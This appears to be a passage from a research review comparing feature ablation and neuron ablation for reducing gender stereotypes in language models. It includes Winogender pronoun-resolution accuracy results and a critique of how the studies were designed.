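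The most influential features respond to dates, numbers, program code and technical language, which is a further reason to doubt that the ablation targeted stereotypes. Shan and Mueller propose that the model uses formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to gender. More simply, some of these features may help the model write a list in the required format, which would also explain the rise in perplexity.

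### A test with sentences that defy the stereotype

The evidence from pronoun resolution is stronger. Shan and Mueller ablated the gender features found on occupations and tested the model on the 720 Winogender sentences. The pronoun conflicts with the occupation's majority gender in 240 sentences, is "he" or "she" but does not conflict in another 240, and is neutral in the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent. The column for sentences without a conflict was calculated from the published averages.

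| Features ablated | All sentences | Conflict with stereotype | No conflict (calculated) | Neutral pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 69.6 | 87 | 78.8 |
| Attribution | 81.4 | 79.6 | 85 | 79.2 |
| Correlation | 81.3 | 78.6 | 86 | 80.5 |
| Picked by both | 81.1 | 78.3 | 85 | 80.0 |
| Attribution only | 81.2 | 78.9 | 85 | 80.3 |

Ablating the attribution features raised accuracy by ten points where the stereotype misleads and lowered it by about two where the stereotype helps. We would expect this if the model relied less on stereotypes but otherwise resolved pronouns as well as before. Few other interventions have been shown to improve pronoun resolution.

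The test doesn't establish that the selected features were responsible for the gain in accuracy. All four ablations gave nearly the same result, even though the features picked by both methods and those picked by attribution only do not overlap. Ablating the correlation features or the features picked by both methods did not reduce gender bias at all on the lists of occupations, yet it raised accuracy on the conflicting sentences by about nine points. Either many different features carry the stereotype in these sentences, or almost any ablation of this kind makes the model rely on it less. Ablating randomly chosen features would have distinguished these explanations, but the comparison did not include this.

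### Why features may look more selective than neurons

These results seem to contradict those of Veloso and Schütze, who switched off neurons selected for stereotypes and roughly halved Llama's preference for the right word after factually gendered subjects. The studies used different models, units and tasks, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

The difference in models is the hardest to assess. The neuron results come from Llama and OLMo, while Shan and Mueller ran their ablations on Gemma-2. They considered Llama too, but the available autoencoders gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. Gemma may separate stereotypes from factual gender better than the other two.

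The experiment by Marks and colleagues is the best evidence that the choice of unit matters, because it compares features and neurons within one model. But it ablated 55 of each, and ablating 55 neurons may have less effect than ablating 55 features. In their work on verb agreement, about 100 features explained most of Pythia's behaviour, while it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. This difference could explain why ablating the neurons left so much of the gender signal in place, but not why the neurons also carried information about the profession.

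The different tasks probably explain much of the apparent contradiction. Shan and Mueller checked what the model had kept using names rather than words that are gendered by definition, such as "woman" or "sister". They also measured only accuracy, which would not change if an ablation reduced the probability of "Female" after "Mary" from 99% to 70%, because the answer would still be correct. Veloso and Schütze measured probabilities, so they could detect such a loss.

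A weak ablation will look selective on almost any test because it has little effect on anything. A fair comparison would ablate features and neurons in the same model until each reduced the preference for "she" after "nurse" by the same amount, and then measure how much of the preference for "she" remained after "woman".
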